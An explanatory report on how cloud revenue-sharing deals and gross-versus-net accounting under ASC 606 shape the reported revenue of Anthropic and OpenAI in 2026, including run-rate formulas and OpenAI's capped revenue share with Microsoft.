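# Revenue-sharing deals and the reported revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

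## Run rate, recognised revenue, gross and net

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop the large AI models behind the assistants Claude and ChatGPT. Both sell subscriptions to people and firms, and charge software developers by how much they use the models. Many customers buy directly, while others buy through a large cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rents out computing power and offers the models to its own clients. In this cloud channel, the cloud company bills the customer and keeps part of the money.

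When a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider, US accounting rules can lead the AI company to report either the whole $100 as revenue or only the part it receives. Anthropic counts the whole sum on its cloud sales. OpenAI counts only its share of what Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, a summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Investors now have money at stake in this difference. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

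### Run rate and recognised revenue

Most of the headline revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are run rates. A run rate, or annualised revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, assuming the pace stays the same. Martin Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, loosely defined it as the last month's revenue times 12, and complained that it was not quite what investors need to know.

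The formulas that the companies use are a little more exact. OpenAI takes four weeks of revenue and multiplies by 13, The Information reported. Anthropic splits its sales in two:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription fees)

Willison (2026) quoted the same two-part definition from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who had it from a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic has since confirmed it in its prospectus (S-1), the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator, the SEC, before it sells shares to the public. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost exactly a year, and each period contains four of every weekday, so a month with an extra weekend does not distort the figure. Subscribers pay by the month, so multiplying their fees by 13 would count one payment too many. The two companies' formulas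 should give nearly the same result on the same sales, and the large differences come from what each company counts as a sale.

Recognised revenue is the revenue that a company records for a past period under accounting rules. Deloitte's guide *Revenue Recognition* states the core principle that a company records revenue when or as control of the goods or services passes to the customer. The contract and payment dates do not determine when revenue is recorded. If a customer commits to $1 million of model use and uses a tenth of it by the end of the quarter, the seller records $100,000. Customer activity therefore affects when Anthropic can record the revenue in contracts it has already signed, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains.

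Run rate and recognised revenue differ widely for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, and its recognised revenue for the quarter that ended on September 30 was $16.956 billion. Omor Ibne Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, multiplied that quarter's revenue by four to get about $67.8 billion, and put the run rate at the end of September at about $71 billion. About $10 billion of the $13 billion gap is growth during October, after the quarter closed. The other $3 billion or so probably reflects growth within the quarter, since a run rate at the end of September leaves out the weaker weeks of July and August.

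The gap between run rate and recognised revenue was wider in the summer. Anthropic told investors that its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn*. Its latest recognised revenue at that point was $11.5 billion for the second quarter, or $46 billion a year, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and cited in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The run rate was more than 40% above that annualised figure, whereas in November it was about 19% above the annualised third quarter. The size of the gap depends on how fast sales are growing and how long ago the last quarter ended, not on partners or their fees.

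Neither figure is a full year's sales. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in revenue over the first nine months of 2026. If sales stayed at the October pace through December, the fourth quarter would add about $20 billion, bringing the year's total to about $53 billion.

A short window also makes the run rate volatile, because each extra $1 million of usage in the 28 days adds $13 million to it. Anthropic's run rate rose by at most 9% over August and September together, then by about 14% in October alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic cautions in the filing that the run rate is neither revenue under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) nor a forecast, and that it is based on internal data that nobody outside the company has verified. Ehsan adds that holidays can affect the run rate and that it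 can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds in breach of its usage policies. Anthropic also expects the run rate's growth to slow, possibly sharply.

### Who is the principal?

If a cloud company sells $100 million of Claude in the 28 days used to calculate run rate and keeps part of the money, Anthropic has to decide whether to multiply the full $100 million by 13 or only the amount left after the cloud company's share. The same choice determines its recognised revenue, where an accounting rule applies.

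The rule is part of ASC 606, the section of US accounting standards on revenue from customers. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes those standards, gave the rule its present form in 2016. When another party is involved in a sale, FASB (2016) requires the seller to identify the specific good or service the customer will get, and then determine whether it controls that good or service before the customer receives it. A seller with control is a principal and books revenue gross, counting everything the customer pays as revenue and the partner's share as an expense. If the seller lacks control, it is an agent that arranges for someone else to provide the good or service, and it books revenue net, counting only its fee or commission.

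Control here means the ability to direct the use of the good or service and to obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits. A company that holds legal title only briefly before passing it to the customer does not necessarily have control. A company can hire a subcontractor to do the work and still be the principal, provided that it can direct the subcontractor to serve the customer on its behalf.

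Because control of a service is hard to observe, FASB lists three indicators of it.

- **Responsibility for delivery.** The principal usually answers for the promise to the customer, including whether the service is acceptable. With an AI model this could point either way. The AI company built the model and determines how good its answers are, while the cloud company may run the servers and take the call when the service goes down.
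- **Inventory risk.** A seller that buys goods, or commits to buy them, before it has a customer probably controls them. Software has no warehouse, so the indicator has less to grip. A cloud company that promised to buy a fixed amount of model use, and then had to find takers for it, would carry a risk of this kind.
- **Freedom to set the price.** A seller that decides what the customer pays probably controls what it sells, although FASB notes that an agent can have some room on price too.

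The indicators help companies apply the control test but cannot override it. RevenueHub, a reference site on the revenue rules, stresses that the list is not exhaustive and that applying it can take significant judgment. FASB's older guidance was closer to a checklist. FASB staff found that companies tended to count the indicators on each side or weigh them subjectively, because the guidance gave them no explicit principle to apply. The 2016 update also removed two indicators, payment in the form of a commission and exposure to a customer who fails to pay. So the fact that a cloud company takes its cut as a percentage of the sale is no longer an indicator.

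FASB illustrates the test with examples. In one, a website lets customers buy goods from a range of suppliers and earns 10% of each sale. The suppliers set the prices and ship the goods, and the website is never obliged to supply the goods itself if they fail to. The website is therefore an agent, and its revenue is the 10%. In another, a company works out the specifications of a special machine with its customer and hires a manufacturer to build it and deliver it straight to the customer. The company never handles the machine, but it is still the principal and books the full price, because it manages the whole contract and the manufacturer may not send the machine to anyone else.

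An example about database access in Deloitte's *10.4 Contracts in Which the Entity Is a Principal and an Agent* is closer to the sale of an AI model. A recruitment firm also arranges for its client to use a third party's database. The client licenses the database directly from its provider, which gives technical support and sets the price, and the recruiter does not commit to buying any access in advance. By all three indicators, the recruiter is an agent for the database access, but it remains the principal for its recruitment services. Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations* says FASB confirmed in 2016 that the test applies to each distinct service, not to the contract as a whole. One company can therefore book some sales gross and others net.

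If a cloud company acts as an agent, like the website or the recruiter, the AI company is the principal and books the full price. Anthropic takes this position, and *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company kept to it in its prospectus, booking sales through cloud marketplaces gross. If the cloud company instead obtains the right to offer a model as its own service, under its own terms and prices, the cloud company is the principal. The AI company is then more a supplier to the cloud company than its agent, but either way it records only what the cloud company pays it. OpenAI takes this view of Azure.

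The rule can support either treatment. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, accounting professor Francine McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the SEC. Lucas Ward, who runs a financial verification firm, told Axios that accounting is "more of an art than a science". That goes a little too far here, because terms such as who sets the price are facts that a reader of the contracts could check. Companies must use judgment to weigh those terms when they conflict, and outsiders mostly cannot see the contracts.

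### One $100 sale, booked both ways

The amounts in this example are invented. A customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, and the AI company pays the cloud company a $30 partner fee for distributing the model. The AI company also spends $40 on computing and $20 on everything else. Investors value the business at $500 for every such sale it makes in a year.

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
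|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Reported revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Computing costs | $40 | $40 |
| Partner fee, as an expense | $30 | – |
| Other operating costs | $20 | $20 |
| Operating profit | $10 | $10 |
| Operating margin (operating profit ÷ revenue) | 10% | 14.3% |
| Price-to-sales ratio | 5.0 | 7.1 |

The AI company ends up with the same $10 under either method, and the cash flows are the same, but every ratio that includes revenue changes. Gross booking makes the company look larger, cheaper on the price-to-sales ratio, and less profitable per dollar of sales. An investor who thinks AI companies are worth five times their sales would pay $500 for the business on gross figures and $350 on net ones.

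Under gross booking, gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, depends on how the company classifies the partner's fee. The Decoder reports that Anthropic lists the cloud companies' shares under sales and marketing, an expense that is not deducted when calculating gross margin. If computing is the only direct cost in the example, the gross margin is 60% under gross booking and 43% under net booking. If the company also counted the fee as a direct cost, the margin under gross booking would be 30%.

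Gross and net revenue grow at the same rate if the partners' fee and the proportion of sales made through partners stay the same. The growth rates differ when that proportion changes. Suppose partners keep 30% of each sale, and a company has $100 of direct sales and $100 through partners in one year, then $150 and $350 in the next. Its gross revenue rises 150%, from $200 to $500, while its net revenue rises 132%, from $170 to $395. A company whose cloud channel grows faster than its direct sales will therefore report faster growth if it books gross rather than net, and a company moving customers to direct sales will report slower growth if it books gross.

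Net booking would likely lower a whole company's revenue by far less than the 30% in the example, because direct sales carry no partner fee. The reduction is roughly the share of sales made through partners multiplied by the percentage of those sales paid to partners in fees. If 30% of sales go through partners at a 30% fee, revenue falls by 9%. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net booking would lower the company's revenue by about 6% to 10%. Using the latest run rates at the time, $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, Axios calculated that Anthropic would still have led by roughly $19 billion to $21 billion.

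### What is left after partners, and after costs

Reported revenue in the example is $100 under the gross method and $70 under the net method. Retained revenue is $70 under both. The term, which is not part of the accounting rules, means reported revenue minus any revenue shares and partner fees not already deducted. A revenue share is a percentage of a company's sales that a contract gives to a partner. Retained revenue is useful for comparing companies that use different methods, but it is not profit, because the AI company still has to pay for computing, staff and everything else out of the $70.

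For Anthropic, those costs are far larger than any plausible partner fee. It reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue of roughly $16.3 billion. In the third quarter, its revenue rose by 47% from the previous quarter, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Luis Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributed the swing to short-term purchases of computing capacity. For the same quarter, Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating income of $2.463 billion, by its own definition, and a net loss of $23.291 billion, most of it a non-cash charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Booking the cloud sales net would not have changed the operating loss, the adjusted operating income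 or the net loss.

The Information noted in May 2026 that payments to cloud companies inflate some of the figures behind Anthropic and OpenAI's combined 89% share of AI startup revenue. This concerned only reported revenue, and "inflated" here means counted before the company pays its partner, not necessarily false or unlawful. The Decoder describes both companies as following US accounting rules, though OpenAI disputes Anthropic's choice of method. Some of OpenAI's own revenue is inflated in the same sense, because OpenAI reports its sales before deducting the 20% it pays Microsoft.

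## OpenAI's 20% payment to Microsoft

OpenAI owes Microsoft about $20 of every $100 that customers pay for ChatGPT, even if Microsoft had no part in the sale. It owes this money because it promised Microsoft, an early investor, a share of its sales. Microsoft bills separately for the servers that run OpenAI's models. Anthropic, by contrast, owes partner fees only when a partner sells Claude.

### From the 2019 investment to the April 2026 terms

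Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in June 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). It has committed $13 billion in total and had paid $11.9 billion of that by June 30, 2026, according to Microsoft filings reported by Lu (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Under the original terms, Microsoft received, among other things, a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to The Information's *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share* (2025).

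The two companies have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025. The October 2025 revision came with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. The revision kept the revenue share, but Microsoft announced only that OpenAI would pay the same amount "over a longer period of time". In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, the technology writer Ed Zitron could not establish what this meant. The research firm Sacra, in *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, interpreted it as an extension of the 20% share from 2030 to 2032, which is no longer the term, if it ever was.

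Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms in matching posts on April 27. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI models. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is not exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

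The words about technology progress refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. The earlier terms tied the payments to AGI, and the October version called for an independent panel to verify it, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Quartz explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what each side owes. Both companies seem to have given something up. OpenAI can no longer end the payments early through a finding of AGI, and Microsoft no longer collects 20% of OpenAI's sales without limit.

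Neither company's post gives the percentage or the size of the cap. Both numbers come from unnamed people, but the evidence for the 20% is better. The Information reported that rate in October 2024, and in April 2026 a person with knowledge of the deal told CNBC that it would stay the same. The $38 billion cap comes from one report by The Information in May 2026, which cited one person. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions outside business hours (Palyekar and Singh, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion*). Business Chief and several analysts have since treated the $38 billion as settled, apparently based on the same report.

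It is also unclear which sales the 20% applies to. The Verge, as quoted by Zitron, described it as a share of revenue from ChatGPT and the API, through which software developers use OpenAI's models. Sacra describes it as a share of total revenue. The difference will matter more as OpenAI adds other businesses. OpenAI projects $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for 2026, according to *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the financial data firm PitchBook. Counting advertising would add up to $500 million to the payment.

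### The payment in OpenAI's 2025 accounts

A prospectus could answer many of these questions, but OpenAI had not published one by early December 2026. On June 8 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 to the SEC but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). OpenAI has since moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking more money at a higher valuation in September (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI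 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

The best substitute for a prospectus is a leak of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. Zitron published the main figures in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified the documents. OpenAI declined to comment, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Revenue was $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, and the operating loss was $20.92 billion. The net loss was larger, at $60.35 billion, mainly because of a $41.55 billion fair-value charge connected with the restructuring. OpenAI allocated part of the net loss to other holders, which left $38.53 billion attributable to the company itself.

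The Information reports that OpenAI states its revenue before deducting Microsoft's share, which implies that the share is somewhere in OpenAI's expenses. At the full rate, it would be 20% of $13.07 billion, or about $2.6 billion. The leaked figures don't list it separately, but they do show how much of each expense went to Microsoft. All the percentages below except the total are from Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*.

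| OpenAI's expenses in 2025 | Total | To Microsoft | Microsoft's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.047 billion | 81% |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.527 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.042 billion | 3% |
| All expenses | $34 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

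A payment of $2.6 billion cannot be in sales and marketing or in general and administrative expenses, because Microsoft's part of those two lines totals only $569 million. It must therefore be in cost of revenue or research and development. Cost of revenue fits better, since the payment rises with every sale and is unrelated to research.

If OpenAI does record the payment in cost of revenue, its gross margin is hard to compare with Anthropic's, because Anthropic records the cloud companies' shares in sales and marketing. OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was about 43% on these figures. Moving $2.6 billion from cost of revenue to sales and marketing would raise it to about 63%.

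Figures that Zitron published in November 2025 from other leaked documents complicate this reading. According to these documents, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion with Azure in the first nine months of 2025 on inference, the computing needed to answer users' requests. That is more than the $6.047 billion that OpenAI recorded as cost of revenue from Microsoft for the whole year. If the revenue share accounted for $2.6 billion of that cost, only $3.4 billion would be left for inference. So either OpenAI records much of its inference under research and development, or the two sets of documents define inference differently. Cost of revenue is still the most likely place for the payment, but the published figures do not prove it.

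The size of the payment is uncertain too. The documents from November 2025 also listed Microsoft's quarterly revenue-share receipts, which were well below 20% of OpenAI's reported revenue. They came to $493.8 million in 2024, or 13% of OpenAI's $3.7 billion, and $454.7 million in the first half of 2025, or less than 11% of a reported $4.3 billion. Zitron took the shortfall as a reason to doubt the revenue figures. The audited accounts have since confirmed the $3.7 billion for 2024 and put 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, a total that Zitron could not see OpenAI reaching at the time. The shortfall must therefore be explained by the payments, not the revenue figures.

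The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* offered one explanation for the shortfall, which is that the leaked amounts were net of Microsoft's own revenue-share payments to OpenAI. This probably explains some of the shortfall, but apparently not all of it. For the first half of 2025, 20% of OpenAI's $4.3 billion in revenue would have been $860 million, about $405 million more than the leaked amount. But the audited accounts show that Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in all of 2025. Some revenue may have been exempt from the 20% share, or the leaked documents may have been incomplete.

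The leaked receipts, which total $865.9 million through September, allow a low estimate for 2025. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, at $411 million, the year's total would be about $1.3 billion, and adding back everything Microsoft paid OpenAI brings it to $1.6 billion. The high estimate comes from The Information, which reported that OpenAI told some shareholders in 2025 that it expected to share just under 20% of that year's revenue, or close to $2.6 billion, with commercial partners, chiefly Microsoft. The payment for 2025 was therefore probably between $1.6 billion and $2.6 billion, which leaves OpenAI with retained revenue of $10.5 billion to $11.5 billion. Even the low estimate is too large for the two small expense lines. Microsoft's accounts do not narrow the range because, as Lu points out, the $24.1 billion of revenue it recorded from OpenAI in the year to June 2026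 mixes the revenue share with payments for services.

The payment is a large deduction from revenue but a small part of OpenAI's losses. Without it, the operating loss for 2025 would still have been at least $18.3 billion.

OpenAI may also record the expense in one year and pay the cash in another. It owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, more than a full year's revenue share, though the leaked figures do not separate unpaid revenue share from unpaid computing bills. The October 2025 wording about a longer period would fit OpenAI owing the same total but paying it later.

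### What the $38 billion cap changes

At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the reported $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue, if the cap counts only new payments. Axios used a run rate of $40 billion for OpenAI in its summer comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI. If sales stayed at that level from May 2026 through December 2030, they would total about $187 billion, and Microsoft would receive about $37 billion. The cap would therefore cost Microsoft almost nothing if OpenAI stopped growing. If OpenAI kept growing, the cap would exempt nearly all of the added revenue from the payment.

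How soon OpenAI reaches the cap depends mostly on how fast its revenue grows. Rolfes expects it to happen around 2028, but some other figures in the same note point to a later date. The note includes a revenue target of roughly $30 billion for 2026 and a projection of roughly $62 billion for 2028. Even if 2027 revenue matched the 2028 projection, the three years would total only about $154 billion. OpenAI would need considerably more than that to reach the cap in 2028, which its latest run rate makes possible.

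Neither company has announced when the cap starts counting. It could be from the April 2026 amendment, the October 2025 restructuring, or the beginning of the partnership. OpenAI's revenue for 2024, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 totaled about $22.5 billion, and its earlier revenue was small. At the full 20%, Microsoft's share would be about $4.5 billion. If those payments count, $33.5 billion of the cap was left at the end of March 2026, and OpenAI would use it up after another $168 billion of revenue instead of $190 billion. The difference would be smaller if the actual payments were as low as the leaked documents suggest. A company with sales of $60 billion a year would make up the $22 billion difference in less than five months, so the starting date matters less than the growth rate. It is also unknown whether the cap applies to the amounts OpenAI records as owed or to the cash it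 pays.

Estimates of what the cap saves OpenAI depend even more heavily on growth. Business Chief puts the saving at $97 billion through 2030, the top of Rolfes's range of $70 billion to $97 billion. If OpenAI pays $38 billion and saves $97 billion, it would have paid $135 billion without the cap, which at 20% requires $675 billion of revenue. The bottom of the range requires $540 billion. From 2026 to 2030, these totals average $135 billion and $108 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion in 2025.

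Rolfes bases the range on OpenAI's own projections. Elsewhere in the note, Rolfes contrasts those projections with a much lower figure for 2030 revenue, $90 billion to $120 billion. If revenue grew steadily from $30 billion in 2026 to $62 billion in 2028 and $120 billion in 2030, it would total about $340 billion over the five years. OpenAI would then reach the cap during 2029 and save about $30 billion. The $97 billion is better understood as what OpenAI would save if it met its most ambitious targets.

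The next table shows how the average rate falls as OpenAI's sales grow, with the cap counting only new payments.

| OpenAI's total revenue through 2030 | Payment at 20%, no cap | Payment with the cap | Average rate paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | 20% |
| $340 billion | $68 billion | $38 billion | 11.2% |
| $540 billion | $108 billion | $38 billion | 7.0% |
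| $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | 5.6% |

Under the reported terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until it has paid $38 billion, and then the rate drops to zero. OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion in sales, so describing the deal as "20% through 2030" overstates the burden if it sells more than that by then. The end date matters only if OpenAI grows too slowly to reach the cap. OpenAI had been aiming for a lower burden since at least 2025, when it told some shareholders that the portion of revenue it shares with partners would fall to roughly 8% by the end of the decade, leaving it with over $50 billion more. The reported terms limit the total payment instead of gradually lowering the rate.

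An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any single year. Rolfes estimates that the cap had already reduced the effective rate to 5% in the first quarter of 2026, which would make the charge about $0.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the announced terms, because the quarter ended four weeks before the amendment and the companies kept the percentage unchanged. The 5% is close to the average in the last row of the table, so it may come from spreading $38 billion over all the revenue that OpenAI hopes for by 2030. Rolfes also notes that the charge for the quarter would be about $1.1 billion at the contract rate.

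The drop from 20% to zero will not appear in OpenAI's reported revenue. Suppose OpenAI sells $80 billion in the last full year of payments and $100 billion in the first full year without them. Its reported revenue would rise by 25%, while its retained revenue would rise by 56%, from $64 billion to $100 billion. After that, the revenue share would no longer cause a difference between the two figures.

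Rolfes considers the terms after 2030 the most important undisclosed risk for buyers of OpenAI's shares. The announced agreement contains no revenue share after that year, so the risk is that OpenAI will need something from Microsoft and have to offer a new share of its sales to get it. Microsoft will keep its licence to OpenAI's models for two years after the payments end.

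## OpenAI models sold through Microsoft Azure and other clouds

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its Azure cloud customers under a licence. Until April 2026, it paid OpenAI about $20 of every $100 those customers paid for the models, and OpenAI reported only the $20 as revenue. Over the same period, OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its own sales. The two payments are easy to confuse because they involved the same companies and the same rate, but they had opposite effects on OpenAI's accounts.

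### Two payments of 20%

A business that used an OpenAI model on Azure was Microsoft's customer and paid Microsoft. OpenAI regarded Microsoft as the principal in these sales. According to a person with knowledge of the relationship, cited in *Anthropic’s Revenue Math Comes Into Focus* (Muppidi, 2026), this was because Microsoft directly controlled the Azure service and had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property.

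OpenAI therefore used net booking and recorded only the $20 that Microsoft paid it. The other $80 appeared nowhere in OpenAI's accounts.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions itself and records the full price as revenue. The table shows how $100 of each kind of sale appears in OpenAI's accounts under the terms that applied before April 27, 2026.

| | $100 of ChatGPT subscriptions | $100 of OpenAI models on Azure |
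|---|---|---|
| Who bills the customer | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Principal | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's reported revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Revenue share that OpenAI records as an expense | $20 | – |
| OpenAI's retained revenue | $80 | $20 |
| Microsoft's part | $20 | $80 |

In this example, customers spend $200, of which OpenAI reports $120 as revenue and keeps $100. OpenAI kept 20% of an Azure sale, though someone who knows only that it "shares 20% with Microsoft" could easily conclude that it kept 80%.

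In the table, OpenAI owes Microsoft nothing on the $20 it received from Azure sales. If the revenue share applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, as Sacra describes it, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $4 of that $20.

The two kinds of retained revenue also differed in profitability. OpenAI has to pay for the servers that run ChatGPT out of its $80. Microsoft controlled the Azure service, so it presumably paid to run the models there, and OpenAI's $20 would have been almost all profit.

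Mixing up the two payments can also distort estimates of OpenAI's revenue. Leaked documents put Microsoft's revenue-share receipts for the second quarter of 2024 at $109.5 million. Zitron divided this by 20% to estimate that OpenAI's revenue was at least $547.5 million. But OpenAI's run rate was then about $3.4 billion, or $850 million a quarter, and The Information reported that 5% of it was OpenAI's cut of Azure sales. At that rate, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $162 million to $170 million for the quarter, and Microsoft would have owed OpenAI about $43 million. The difference is $119 million to $128 million, slightly above the leaked figure. Growth could explain the remaining gap, because the run rate came from the end of the quarter. The Decoder's suggestion that the leaked receipts were net of Microsoft's own payments fits this quarter well, but it does not fully explain the figures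 for 2025.

### The end of Microsoft's payments

Microsoft's April 27 announcement says that "Microsoft will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI," but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) specifies that Microsoft had been paying this share on the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud. In return for ending these payments, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models.

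OpenAI no longer gets $20 from each $100 of Azure sales, and Microsoft keeps it all. OpenAI still gets $80 from each $100 of ChatGPT subscriptions, before computing costs, until its payments to Microsoft reach their cap. It therefore has more reason to win customers away from Azure, although it has agreed to release its products there first in most cases.

Neither company gave the size of the change in its announcement. The clearest evidence is the $303 million that Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025, which was 2.3% of OpenAI's revenue. If all of it was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales, customers spent about $1.5 billion on OpenAI's models through Azure. Counting all of that spending as revenue would have added $1.2 billion, or 9%, to OpenAI's total.

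The payment had grown more slowly than the rest of OpenAI's business. In June 2024, Azure accounted for 5% of OpenAI's run rate, or about $170 million a year. That amount had nearly doubled by 2025, while OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled from its 2024 level.

The loss could be larger in 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, reported that gross booking would increase OpenAI's run rate by as much as $8 billion. If that amount was the 80% of Azure sales that OpenAI left out, its booked share was as much as $2 billion a year, more than six times the $303 million Microsoft paid in 2025. Azure sales would have had to grow extremely fast to reach that level by April. The $303 million figure is older but comes from audited accounts, so it is probably more reliable.

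Even the smaller sum mattered more to OpenAI's profit than to its revenue. If OpenAI had almost no costs on the $303 million, it would need about $700 million of ordinary sales at its 2025 gross margin of 43% to replace the lost gross profit.

### Sales through Amazon

OpenAI gave up the Azure income to gain flexibility, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Many businesses already use Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and OpenAI is betting that they will buy its models more readily there. In February, OpenAI and Amazon had already made AWS the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). Amazon also said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

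The day after the Microsoft amendment, OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview of its models on Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) said that in less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster than any other provider's. Because OpenAI's sales there started from zero, their rapid growth is a poor guide to their size.

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Terra, one of its commercial models, on Amazon Bedrock, according to the AWS marketplace listing *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*. AWS bills the customer. But AWS itself sells OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

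The name on the listing does not determine how OpenAI books the sale, because the accounting rule depends on control. The public terms point in both directions:

- **Price.** Bedrock prices generally match what OpenAI charges its direct customers, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. This suggests that OpenAI sets them, which would favour gross booking.
- **Responsibility for delivery.** Customers must accept OpenAI's licence agreement, but Amazon's commercial terms also apply. AWS runs the servers and manages access to the models, and in its standard settings it does not share customers' requests or the models' answers with OpenAI. Amazon therefore does much more than collect the money.
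- **Inventory risk.** Customers pay for what they use. The listing does not reveal whether Amazon has promised OpenAI a minimum amount, which would favour net booking.

OpenAI could reasonably argue for booking sales gross on these terms. Anthropic is also the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and it books those sales gross. Amazon lacks exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, which are one of the two reasons for treating Microsoft as principal.

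Even so, OpenAI appears to book at least some of these sales net. In March, before the sales began, Muppidi wrote that it was not yet clear how OpenAI would account for them. In October, Mills (2026) wrote in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI records only its share of "certain partner sales". Reuters reported instead, in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, that OpenAI does not include revenue from sales through partners such as AWS and Google Cloud. Taken literally, that would mean OpenAI never counts the money it receives from Amazon as revenue. Mills's version is more plausible, and the Reuters wording probably means that OpenAI does not record the full price customers pay.

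The word "certain" may matter, because OpenAI can treat each service differently. Since November, businesses have also been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software. If OpenAI runs that product itself and Amazon only handles the purchase, the case for gross booking is stronger than on Bedrock. Such sales could become important. In *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026), OpenAI's partnerships chief, Colleen Kapase, pointed out that many large customers have already committed big budgets to a cloud company. They can spend those budgets in its marketplace.

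Neither the AWS listing nor OpenAI's documentation gives Amazon's cut. Suppose Amazon keeps 30% and customers buy OpenAI's models through it at a rate of $10 billion a year. OpenAI's run rate would rise by $10 billion if it booked those sales gross, or by $7 billion if it booked them net. Either way, OpenAI would receive $7 billion a year from Amazon.

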